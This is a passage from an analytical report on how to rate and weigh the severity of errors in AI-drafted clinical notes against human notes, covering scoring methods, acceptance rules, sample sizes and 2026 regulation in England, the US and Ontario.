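Separating missing information from false information doesn't show how much harm each error could do. To test whether equal error rates mean equal harm, someone has to judge how severe each error is. Researchers have used several scales for this, and how they add up the ratings can decide which note looks safer.

### The scales in use

The simplest scales have two levels. Zhou and colleagues sorted errors in dictated notes by whether they were clinically significant. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, call an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Treloar and colleagues also used "major" and "minor", but they graded the points raised in conversation rather than the interns' mistakes, so a small slip in an important plan counts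 as an error on a major point.

Other teams started with a harm scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Hospitals use it to report incidents that have already happened, so the teams adapted it to cover harm that an error might cause.

| Used for | Levels | Severe errors | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictated notes (Zhou and colleagues) | 2 | Clinically significant | – |
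| AI notes of mock consultations (Asgari and colleagues) | 2 | Major | – |
| AI notes of simulated visits (Anderson and colleagues) | 0–4 | 2 or more: moderate-to-severe harm | Death |
| Discharge summaries and ward-round records | 0–7 | 4 or more: permanent harm | Death |
| AI notes of real visits (Taylor and colleagues) | 0–5 | 4 or 5 | Serious and imminent risk |
| AI notes of simulated visits (Draper and colleagues) | 1–5 | 4 or 5: "very relevant" or fatal | Death |

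The same severity score, even the top one, can mean different things. A 4 means possible death on Anderson's scale but possible permanent harm on the scale for discharge summaries. In Taylor's pilot, the errors given the top score of 5 included the omission of a CT scan that the clinician had discussed, while a false statement that a patient was on methadone got a 3. Each physician rated their own drafts, so nobody checked whether the physicians agreed with each other.

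### Seven products and eight consultations

Draper and colleagues recorded eight simulated primary care consultations, averaging about seven minutes each, and played the same audio to seven AI scribes between August 2024 and January 2025. Four doctors independently rated the severity of every error from 1 to 5, and the team used the average rating as the error's weight, *w*.

The article reports the results as percentages. These are the smallest whole counts that fit them:

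| Type of error | Errors | Rated 4 or more | Share rated 4 or more | Share of all severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 171 | 9 | 5.3% | 60% |
| Factual inaccuracy | 17 | 3 | 17.6% | 20% |
| Hallucination | 16 | 3 | 18.8% | 20% |
| All | 204 | 15 | 7.4% | 100% |

A hallucination was more than three times as likely as an omission to be severe, but omissions were more than ten times as common, so they accounted for most of the severe errors. A clinician who notices a hallucination should take it seriously, while a hospital that wants fewer dangerous notes has more to gain from reducing omissions.

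There were few severe errors, so if the doctors had rated one hallucination differently, the 18.8% would have become 12.5% or 25%. The 56 notes had about one severe error for every four notes. The team lists a comparison with human notes as future work.

Other evaluations support the finding that false statements are individually worse than omissions. Asgari and colleagues rated 44% of hallucinations (84 of 191) and 17% of omissions (286 of 1,712) as major. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports that a hospital in Japan, using the same rule, rated 10 of 19 hallucinations in AI-drafted discharge summaries as major. Both shares of hallucinations are far above Draper's 18.8%, probably in part because an error can affect a patient's management without being "very relevant" or fatal. Omissions still made up 77% of the major errors in Asgari's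 evaluation because they were much more common, and 9 of the 13 worst errors in Anderson's test involved omissions.

Taylor's pilot is the exception. Physicians gave 21 errors a severity score of 4 or 5, and only a third of these were omissions (7, alongside 9 hallucinations and 5 misplaced remarks). The physicians relied on memory, so they may have missed other severe omissions.

### Adding up the ratings

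Draper's team combined the weights into two scores for each note. The linear score is the sum of the weights. The exponential score is the sum of *e^w − e* for each weight *w*, where *e* is about 2.718, so each step up the scale adds more than the last.

| Weight | Meaning | Linear score | Exponential score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not relevant | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Negligible, such as a drug's brand name instead of its generic name | 2 | 4.67 |
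| 3 | Could bear on a diagnosis or treatment | 3 | 17.4 |
| 4 | Could delay a diagnosis or affect treatment | 4 | 51.9 |
| 5 | Could lead to death | 5 | 146 |

The choice between them can reverse a comparison. Suppose a human note has ten errors of weight 2 and one of weight 3, while an AI note of the same visit has four errors of weight 2 and one of weight 4.

| Way of scoring | Human note | AI note | Better note |
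|---|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 10 + 1 = 11 | 4 + 1 = 5 | AI |
| Linear score | 10 × 2 + 3 = 23 | 4 × 2 + 4 = 12 | AI |
| Exponential score | 10 × 4.67 + 17.4 ≈ 64 | 4 × 4.67 + 51.9 ≈ 71 | Human |

The AI note has less than half as many errors and about half the linear score, but one serious mistake makes its exponential score worse.

Linear scoring is hard to defend at the extremes. Three brand names in place of generic ones score 6, more than the 5 for an error that could kill the patient. Taylor and colleagues also used a linear method, taking 0.2 points off a four-point quality score for each step of severity. A draft with one hallucination of the most severe kind and no other faults still scores 3 out of 4. Nineteen of their drafts had an error rated 4 or 5, but only 11 drafts scored below 3, so at least eight with a serious error scored 3 or better.

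The exponential curve avoids this, since it takes 32 brand names to outweigh one potentially fatal error. But 32, like three, comes from the choice of weights rather than from medical fact, and nothing about patients makes *e* the right base. Draper's team argues that harm rises faster than the ratings do, and concedes that exponential weighting is uncommon in medicine.

In the invented example, the base matters a great deal. If *b* replaces *e*, the two notes tie when

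10(*b*² − *b*) + (*b*³ − *b*) = 4(*b*² − *b*) + (*b*⁴ − *b*),

which simplifies to *b*² = 6, or a base of about 2.45. With a base of 2, the AI note is better, at 22 against 26. With a base of 3, the human note is better, at 84 against 102. An evaluator who chose the base after seeing the ratings could therefore choose the winner.

### Averages and disagreements

Averaging the ratings before applying the exponential curve can hide one doctor's high rating. Suppose four doctors rate an error 2, 2, 2 and 5. Their average is 2.75, which gives an exponential score of about 13. Converting each rating first gives scores of 4.67, 4.67, 4.67 and 146, which average about 40. Draper's team averaged first, so an error that two doctors rated 5 and the others rated 3 and 2 would average 3.75 and not count as severe.

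The alarmed doctor may be wrong, or may have noticed a drug interaction that the others missed. Before calculating a score, a team can find out which by asking the doctors to explain any wide disagreement. Anderson's two raters similarly discussed every difference of two points or more until they were within one point of each other. They reported 98.1% agreement before those discussions. However, that figure counts one-point differences on a five-level scale as agreement and seems to include the key elements that the notes recorded correctly, which gave the raters little to disagree about.

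Agreement is much lower when raters work alone. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, asked 287 nurses at two Korean hospitals to rate the harm in nine incidents. Their kappa was only 0.21 out of a possible 1. For a mislabelled specimen, 110 nurses chose moderate harm and 103 chose the category for a patient's death. Earlier studies that used the AHRQ scale found kappas of 0.45 and 0.48, which are still only moderate.

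Having the same raters judge both kinds of note, without knowing which is which, prevents a strict rater from penalising only one kind, but it doesn't remove the effect of strictness. If the doctors in the invented example had rated every error one point higher, the AI note would again have the better exponential score, at about 215 to the human note's 226.

### People and models on the same scale

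The best test of the third premise comes from two studies in which the same blinded reviewers rated errors by physicians and by language models. Multiplying the number of errors by the average harm per error gives an approximate linear total for each document:

| Documents | Errors per document | Average harm per error (0–7) | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries: physicians | 1.82 | 1.34 | 2.4 |
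| Discharge summaries: GPT-4 Turbo | 2.91 | 1.35 | 3.9 |
| Ward-round records: physicians | 1.38 | 1.32 | 1.8 |
| Ward-round records: GPT-5.1 | 2.31 | 1.35 | 3.1 |
| Ward-round records: DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.56 | 1.38 | 3.5 |

The average error had about the same potential for harm whether a model or a person made it. This supports the third premise for these documents, but the argument from human error still fails because the models made more errors.

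The results are less clear for the worst errors. In the discharge summaries, the model made only one more error that could cause permanent harm than the physicians did, and nearly all such errors were omissions. In the ward-round study, reviewers gave a harm score of 4 or more to 2 of the physicians' 256 records, 5 of GPT-5.1's and 8 of DeepSeek's. The paper reports this difference as significant, but counts this small could easily differ by chance.

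When reviewers scored each discharge summary as a whole, the model's average score for potential harm was more than twice the physicians', but its approximate total in the table is only 1.6 times theirs. Several modest errors together may worry a doctor more than the sum of their separate ratings suggests, perhaps because they give a misleading picture of the patient.

These models worked from written records. An AI scribe that mistranscribes drug names might make worse errors than they did, so the premise still needs testing on visit notes.

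### Potential harm and likelihood

All of these ratings describe harm that could happen, but most errors cause none. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* examined children's prescriptions before and after a change from paper to software. Patients' records showed harm associated with about 10 of every 1,000 prescribing errors before the change and 9 afterwards. A panel was certain that the error had caused the harm in only 4 of the 21 children affected. A mistake in a clinical note usually reaches the patient less directly than one in a prescription, because somebody has to read the note and act on it first.

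Asgari and colleagues combined severity with likelihood, using a method from medical device safety. They had GPT-4 write 450 notes in 18 experiments, each with 25 transcripts and a different prompt or procedure. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. For the major errors, the team rated the possible consequence on a five-level scale from minor to catastrophic. The level depends on both the injury and the number of patients affected, so one death is "major" and several deaths are "catastrophic".

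The likelihood scale also has five levels, from very low (under 1%) to very high (over 90%), and a grid converts each combination of consequence and likelihood into a risk score. But likelihood means how often the error appears in notes, rather than how often it then harms a patient. An error rated "very low" can also happen often in a busy service. If an error affects just under 1% of notes, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would encounter it about once a week.

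The team, all of whom worked for the AI company Tortus, concluded that its best set-ups made fewer major errors than people make when writing notes. The human figure, one error and four omissions per note, came from Moramarco and colleagues. It includes errors of every severity, while the software figure includes only major ones.

The software's advantage is smaller in a like-for-like count. Its two best set-ups left out 84 and 54 sentences that the doctors thought belonged in the 25 notes, or 3.4 and 2.2 per note, compared with four omissions per human note. However, different graders counted the human errors, and the company had refined its prompts on the consultations it used for scoring. The company also had clinicians write notes from the transcripts and graded them by its own method. Those notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

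### Expected harm

A fuller measure would follow each error from the draft to the patient:

**Expected harm = the sum, over all errors, of (chance of surviving review × chance of being acted on × harm if acted on)**

An omission is "acted on" when someone makes a decision that the missing fact would have changed. Raters should score the last term as if the error has been acted on. If they lower the score because they doubt anyone would rely on the error, the formula counts that doubt twice.

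An error's severity is a poor predictor of whether it will survive review. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes Dutch drafts in which pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, became "plantenzorg" (plant care) and the heart drug nebivolol became a report that the patient was having no fun. A wrong drug can be dangerous, but almost any reader would catch these errors. Reviewers are more likely to miss a wrong but plausible dose. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* predicts that AI errors may generally be harder to notice than clinicians' own, but it does not measure this.

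To apply the formula to the two invented notes, we use the exponential scores as a stand-in for harm. We assume that the clinician signs the human note without a separate review and catches half the errors in the AI draft. We also assume that readers act on 5% of the lesser errors, many of which are template text, and on 20% of serious errors like the one in the AI note, which might be a wrong dose in the plan.

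| Errors | Harm scores added up | Chance of surviving review | Chance of being acted on | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human note, all eleven | 64.1 | 100% | 5% | 3.2 |
| AI note, four of weight 2 | 18.7 | 50% | 5% | 0.5 |
| AI note, one of weight 4 | 51.9 | 50% | 20% | 5.2 |

After a review that removes half its errors, the AI note's expected harm is still 5.7, compared with 3.2 for the human note. Clinicians would have to catch about 74% of errors like the serious one to bring the AI note down to the human note's level. If readers were no more likely to act on that error than on the others, the AI note's expected harm would be only 1.8.

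Researchers have some evidence for the first term, from studies of how well clinicians review drafts, and ratings for the third, but almost no evidence for the second. Until a study tracks how errors in signed notes affect later decisions, evaluators should try a range of values for the second term and report whether the verdict changes. Where possible, they should also estimate the probabilities separately for each error.

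### Human notes that could be rescored

Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, ask whether errors in AI-written notes carry different risks from errors in human-written ones, and call for systematic measurement of harm. Some of the human-written notes needed for that measurement already exist.

| Human notes | Already available | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mock consultations used by Asgari and colleagues | Public transcripts and notes, AI notes of the same consultations | Severity ratings on a finer scale |
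| Visits by actors (Saul Weiner's team) | 636 errors, recordings and scripts | Severity ratings, AI notes |
| Surgical ward rounds (Treloar and colleagues) | Films, major and minor points | Ratings of the mistakes themselves, AI notes |
| Emergency visits (Berdahl and colleagues) | Unsupported entries sorted by relevance to the complaint | Errors in the diagnosis and plan |
| Dictated notes (Zhou and colleagues) | Significant errors before and after review | Errors in what the physician dictated |
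| Scribes' notes (Pranaat and colleagues) | Films and an expert's notes | A check of which extra details were false |

The mock consultations are the easiest place to start, because anyone can obtain them and AI notes of the same conversations are simple to produce. The unannounced visits by actors would provide a more realistic baseline.

The training visits used in Anderson's test are the best material for testing human scribes. Scribes could write notes from the same recordings, and graders could use the existing lists of key elements and harm scale. Biro and colleagues sorted their 127 AI errors by type but didn't rate their severity, so someone would need to rate those errors before comparing their severity with that of errors in human notes.

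Rating the errors would not take long. In *Assessing the severity of medication administration errors identified in an observational study* (Assunção-Costa, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), a doctor, a nurse and two pharmacists each scored 67 drug errors from 0 to 10 in about 50 minutes. The method requires at least three judges. At that pace, each judge could rate all 636 errors from the actors' visits in about eight hours, although errors in notes may take longer to assess. Publishing every judge's ratings, not only the averages, would let other researchers see the disagreements and test a different curve.

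## Rules for deciding what is safe enough

The fourth premise of the argument from human error is that matching present practice is good enough. Safety engineers, drug regulators and hospitals use different rules for accepting risk, and not all of them treat present practice as the standard. Five rules could apply to AI scribes:

| Rule | An AI scribe passes if | Does the rule need human notes? |
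|---|---|---|
| No worse than present practice | Its notes carry no more risk than the notes they replace | Yes |
| No worse by more than a set margin | Any shortfall is smaller than an amount agreed in advance | Yes |
| Risk as low as reasonably practicable | The clinic has taken every precaution that is worth its cost | No |
| Fixed ceiling | Severe errors stay below a set rate | No |
| Benefit against risk | The expected gains outweigh the expected harm | Usually, to measure what changes |

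The case for the first rule is that patients are no worse off overall after the switch. French railway engineers have a similar principle, GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"), under which a new system must carry no more total risk than an equivalent existing one. A new train may therefore be more prone to one kind of accident if it is less prone to others. Likewise, an AI scribe that invented more diagnoses could still pass if it made up for them by omitting fewer allergies. Applying GAMAB also means assuming that the existing system is acceptable, which is reasonable when regulators have already approved it.

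The second rule comes from drug trials. No study can prove that two error rates are identical, so researchers agree on the largest shortfall they will accept, called the non-inferiority margin, and test whether the data rule out a larger one. In the Mayo Clinic comparison of AI and human scribes, the confidence interval for the AI-assisted notes' shortfall reached 3.58 points for children and 5.43 for adults. With a margin of 4 points, the AI scribe would pass for children, even though its notes were measurably worse than the human scribes', and fail for adults, where the difference could have been due to chance. It would fail for both groups with a margin of 3 points and pass for both with a margin of 6, so evaluators have to set the margin before they see the scores.

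British safety law has long required employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. Suppose 300 of a clinic's 1,000 AI drafts have an omission. If the fact-checking software that Fox and colleagues tested did as well there, it would catch about 74 of the 300 and raise up to 27 false alarms. Clinicians spending a minute on each alert would recover the 74 missing facts in less than two hours. Unless the software were very expensive, this rule would require the clinic to add it, even if the AI notes were already better than the doctors' notes.

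A fixed ceiling might allow a potentially fatal error in no more than one signed note in 1,000. Its main advantage is that a dangerous error doesn't become acceptable just because doctors make it too. But somebody has to choose the number, and a ceiling stricter than doctors can meet would rule out software that makes fewer of these errors than doctors but still exceeds the limit.

Weighing benefit against risk lets a clinic accept somewhat worse notes in return for another benefit, such as more time with patients. According to the consultancy 8fold Governance, England's safety standard for manufacturers of health software uses this test last. If a risk is still elevated and no practicable precaution remains, the manufacturer must weigh it against the product's clinical benefits. The difficulty with applying this test to AI scribes is that patients bear the risk of a tool that saves clinicians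 time.

### Objections to parity with humans

Current notes may be too poor to serve as a standard. The emergency doctors in Berdahl's study recorded many examinations that observers did not see, and nobody has approved such notes as safe. Fairweather (2026), in *Who audits the AI scribe?*, explains that an ordinary audit of notes in England checks whether each entry is dated, attributed and legible and includes a plan, but was not designed to test accuracy. The most specific published advice there, from the Royal College of Physicians in 2011, uses ten sets of notes as its example. If 7.8% of notes had a significant error, auditors who did check accuracy would still have a 44% chance of finding no such error in ten notes.

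Rejecting software because its notes are only as good as poor human notes leaves patients with poor notes. Equal quality can therefore justify switching to the software, but both kinds of note should be improved once the comparison has shown that they are poor.

Two of the Swedish women interviewed about mammography raised another objection, that software repeats its errors wherever it is used. Repetition alone doesn't make the software worse, since equal error rates produce the same total number of errors. But it does cluster the errors, because a faulty update can put the same mistake into thousands of records before anyone notices. It also weakens a check that clinicians rely on. A pharmacist who finds the same drug in a GP's note and a hospital's note may treat the second as confirmation of the first, but it may not be if the same product drafted both.

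A vendor can correct a fault for every user at once, which nobody can do for thousands of doctors. But Biro and colleagues warn that updates can also make a product worse, so a clinic that has shown parity for one version has to test again when the vendor changes the model or its instructions.

An equal or lower average error rate can also hide a transfer of risk between patients. Imagine that 8% of human notes have a significant error, and that this rate is the same for every group of patients. An AI scribe makes such errors in 6% of notes for most patients, but in 20% of notes for the one in ten who have a speech impairment or sit in a noisy room. Its average is 7.4%, so it passes, although the risk for that tenth of patients has more than doubled. The railway principle would permit this because it limits only the total risk.

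The type of visit can affect errors in AI notes as much as the patient's voice does. Draper and colleagues found a median of five errors in AI notes of a consultation about a rash with an uncertain diagnosis, and a median of zero for a headache with a clear diagnosis. The rule should therefore require parity with human notes within each group of patients and each common type of visit. The human notes need the same breakdown because people also mishear accents and struggle with uncertain cases.

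The second version of NHS England's guidance on AI scribes describes liability for errors as "complex and largely uncharted", and warns that a claim may fall on the NHS organisation if the supplier lacks sufficient cover. According to Fairweather, regulators and professional bodies agree that liability still rests with the clinician who signs the note and the organisation that deploys the software. In practice, the clinician may not have written the sentence that contains the error and, on the evidence about review, will miss many errors. The vendor is best placed to fix the product but may pay nothing when it fails. This is a reason to write error reporting and compensation into the contract, but it doesn't show that the notes are more dangerous.

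Supporters of the software object that parity is too strict, because refusing a tool also has drawbacks. Doctors who type during a visit pay less attention to the patient, and typing afterwards leaves less time for the next one. Healthcare Today's *Emergency clinicians in Leeds benefit from AI note-taking tool* (2026) reports that a hospital pilot helped free clinicians' time. In the large randomised trial, however, one product saved less than six minutes per hour of writing, and the other made no significant difference. Health Innovation West Midlands' *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)*, a page for an NHS support programme, says the effects on cost and safety are still not well understood.

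Time saved must also benefit patients before it can offset a risk to them. Health Innovation Network's *What is a minute saved by AVT worth to the NHS?* (2026) recommends ways to turn saved minutes into benefits for patients, staff and services, which suggests that the benefits don't follow automatically. A clinic that can show its patients benefit from the time saved has grounds for a small margin, but it would still need to measure the errors to know whether it had stayed within that margin.

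The fourth premise therefore holds only in a narrower form. Matching present practice justifies a switch if the match extends to serious errors and to each group of patients, and if the clinic keeps making the improvements it can reasonably afford.

### The rules applied to the same evidence

The five products in Anderson's test got about 74% of key elements right in their unedited drafts. Whether that passes depends on the human baseline. The table uses an illustrative margin of 5% of each scale and ignores statistical uncertainty. Where the baseline is clinicians who wrote from recordings, the table uses the AI scores from the same studies, because those studies didn't count key elements.

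| Human baseline | Human notes | AI drafts | Same unit? | No worse? | Within the 5% margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward-round interns | 68% of major points right | 74% of key elements right | Similar | Yes | Yes |
| Scribes in a simulation | 50–76% of the expert's elements (probably 38–81%) | 74% of key elements right | Similar | Depends on the scribe | Yes as published, but 81% would put the best scribe out of reach |
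| Clinicians writing from recordings (Reddy and colleagues) | 41.2 out of 50 | 32.6 out of 50 | Yes | No | No |
| Clinicians writing from recordings (Palm and colleagues) | 4.25 out of 5 | 4.20 out of 5 | Yes | No, narrowly | Yes |
| Signed dictated notes | 7.8% of notes with a significant error | 74% of key elements right | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Error-free record | 100% of key elements right | 74% of key elements right | Yes | No | No |

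AI-written notes clearly pass only against interns, who worked in harder conditions and whose discussion points were broader than key elements. We can't tell whether they pass against dictated notes, because a note with 74% of its key elements right may or may not contain a significant error, and the dictation study didn't look for facts that the physician forgot to dictate.

The rules that don't depend on a human baseline can be applied to Anderson's results. Suppose a ceiling allows one error with the potential for moderate-to-severe harm in every ten notes. Product C, which had the fewest such errors in Anderson's test, averaged 1.4 per visit. Even if reviewers removed 91% of them, as transcriptionists did with significant errors in dictation, about one would remain for every eight visits, and the product would fail. Under the rule of reasonable practicability, a clinic that could afford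 one of the commercial products would struggle to defend using the free one, which got about twice as many key elements wrong. The test didn't measure time saved or any other benefit, so its results can't show whether the benefits outweigh the risk.

### What proof would cost

A fair test of parity needs far more notes than any of these studies graded. Suppose evaluators want to show that the share of notes with a significant error is not higher with AI by more than a margin *d*. If both kinds of note really have the same rate *p*, the number needed in each group is about

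*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ *d*².

The constant 1.645 sets a 5% chance of passing for a product that is worse than the human notes by the full margin, and 0.842 sets an 80% chance of passing for a product that is exactly as good as them.

The best available figure for *p* is 7.8%, the share of signed dictated notes with a clinically significant error. For a doctor who writes 100 notes a week, a rise of one percentage point means one more note with such an error each week.

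| Largest rise to rule out | Notes needed in each group | Time to grade both groups at 15 minutes a note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | About 8,900 | 4,450 hours |
| 3 percentage points | About 990 | 495 hours |

The stricter test would take one grader more than two years of full-time work, and the looser one about 12 weeks. A study with 97 notes per group, as in Palm's comparison, could rule out only a rise of about 9.6 points or more, which would more than double the human rate.

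Real studies could need more notes. Graders who checked notes against recordings instead of dictation would probably find more errors. If 30% of human notes had a significant error, a study with a one-percentage-point margin would need about 26,000 notes per group. Similarity between notes by the same clinician also raises the number needed. If each clinician contributed 50 notes and the correlation between them were only 0.02, that number would nearly double. Having the person and the software write up the same visits reduces the number of visits needed if both tend to fail on the same difficult ones. Otherwise, the study still needs close to 8,900 visits.

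A fixed ceiling is easier to test because it needs no human comparison group. If 299 notes contain no severe errors, evaluators can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. But a product with severe errors in 0.5% of notes, half that limit, has only a 22% chance of passing this test.

Few clinics could afford the strict comparison even once, let alone after every update. A national body could spread the cost, since it could test every product against the same set of recorded visits and graded human notes. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* lists 30 suppliers. Testing one product from each with a one-point margin would still require grading about 267,000 AI notes, so a national programme would probably have to accept a wider margin or rely partly on automated graders.

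### What authorities require

As of December 2026, authorities in England, the United States and Ontario ask for testing, monitoring or review, but none has set a human baseline or a maximum error rate for AI-written notes.

England relaxed one requirement during the year. In the second version of its guidance, NHS England said that software that summarises a consultation would probably count as a medical device, and that suppliers needed at least Class I device registration to join the national registry. On 29 July the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published different advice. HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026) reports that the agency does not regulate software as a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises conversations, drafts letters or proposes codes, and a clinician checks the result. Products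 that support diagnosis or treatment, or that place orders without review, still count as devices, according to the trade body techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation*.

In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objected to the change. Fairweather points out that the change leaves most vendors of AI scribes with no legal duty to monitor their products' performance after sale. In October the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in health care, and National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* describes a move towards continuous monitoring of AI medical devices. Scribes that don't count as medical devices may not benefit from that reform.

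The organisations that use the software are responsible for most of the safety checks. Suppliers certify themselves for NHS England's registry, which leaves all assurance to local NHS bodies. The third version of the guidance, updated on 18 November, tells these bodies to appoint a clinical safety officer, assess the risks, have clinicians review every output and audit the notes using data collected independently of the supplier. NHS England has also drafted 15 measures for suppliers to report, including hallucination and omission rates, but describes them as initial. Fairweather finds that nobody has specified how many notes to check, how often to check them, what reference to compare them with or what error rate is acceptable.

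Two safety standards also apply, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy health software. Both require a documented process for finding and controlling risks. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the current versions date from 2018 and don't adequately address the risks of AI and ambient voice technology. Health bodies must "have regard to" these standards, but newer legislation would allow revised versions to bind both health bodies and suppliers. Focus groups for the review favoured stricter requirements for riskier products, which could eventually include accuracy limits for some AI scribes.

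American buyers have less guidance. Biro and colleagues, two of whom work for the vendor Suki, wrote in August 2026 that without established regulatory standards or published performance figures, most organisations must test products themselves or rely on results from vendors and academic centres. In 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, issued voluntary guidance asking hospitals to monitor AI tools locally, assess them for bias and report safety events. The guidance covers health care AI in general and sets no acceptable error rate for notes.

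A 2016 US law excludes some administrative and patient-record software from the medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The FDA may therefore be able to regulate a product that recommends treatment but not one that only drafts notes. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that in October 2026, US and UK officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI.

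Ontario shows what can happen when a buyer tests accuracy but sets no minimum. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, had approved 20 AI scribes for health care providers to buy. The agency gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals checked the resulting notes. All 20 approved products made errors:

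| Error in at least one of the two notes | Approved products |
|---|---|
| Missed key details about the patient's mental health | 17 of 20 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Invented information, such as "no masses found" | 9 of 20 |

These figures are shares of products, so they can't be converted into error rates per note. They may also overstate how well the software performs. Vendors produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

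Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points in the scoring, compared with 159 for a vendor's presence in Ontario. A bidder needed 371 points for approval, and no criterion had a minimum score, so a bidder could have scored zero for accuracy and still been approved. This resembles weighing benefit against risk, except that presence in Ontario counted for about eight times as much as accuracy.

The minister responsible for procurement replied that the errors happened in testing, not in appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. That is true, but the agency then approved the products that made them. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* (2026), doctors who use AI scribes argue that the hallucinations drew too much attention and that the agency's reliance on vendors' unverified claims was the more important finding.

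Supply Ontario rejected the advice to give accuracy, security and bias more weight. It agreed to set minimum scores in future, though it cited only security and privacy as reasons. It also agreed to consider live demonstrations and to explore requiring doctors to confirm they have reviewed each note.

The audit doesn't describe any human-written notes of the two recordings, so it can't show whether doctors would have done better. Supply Ontario could have found out cheaply by asking about ten family doctors to write notes from the same recordings. Two visits are too few to estimate anyone's error rate, but if nearly all the doctors had recorded the right drug, the agency would have had good reason to reject the 12 products that didn't.
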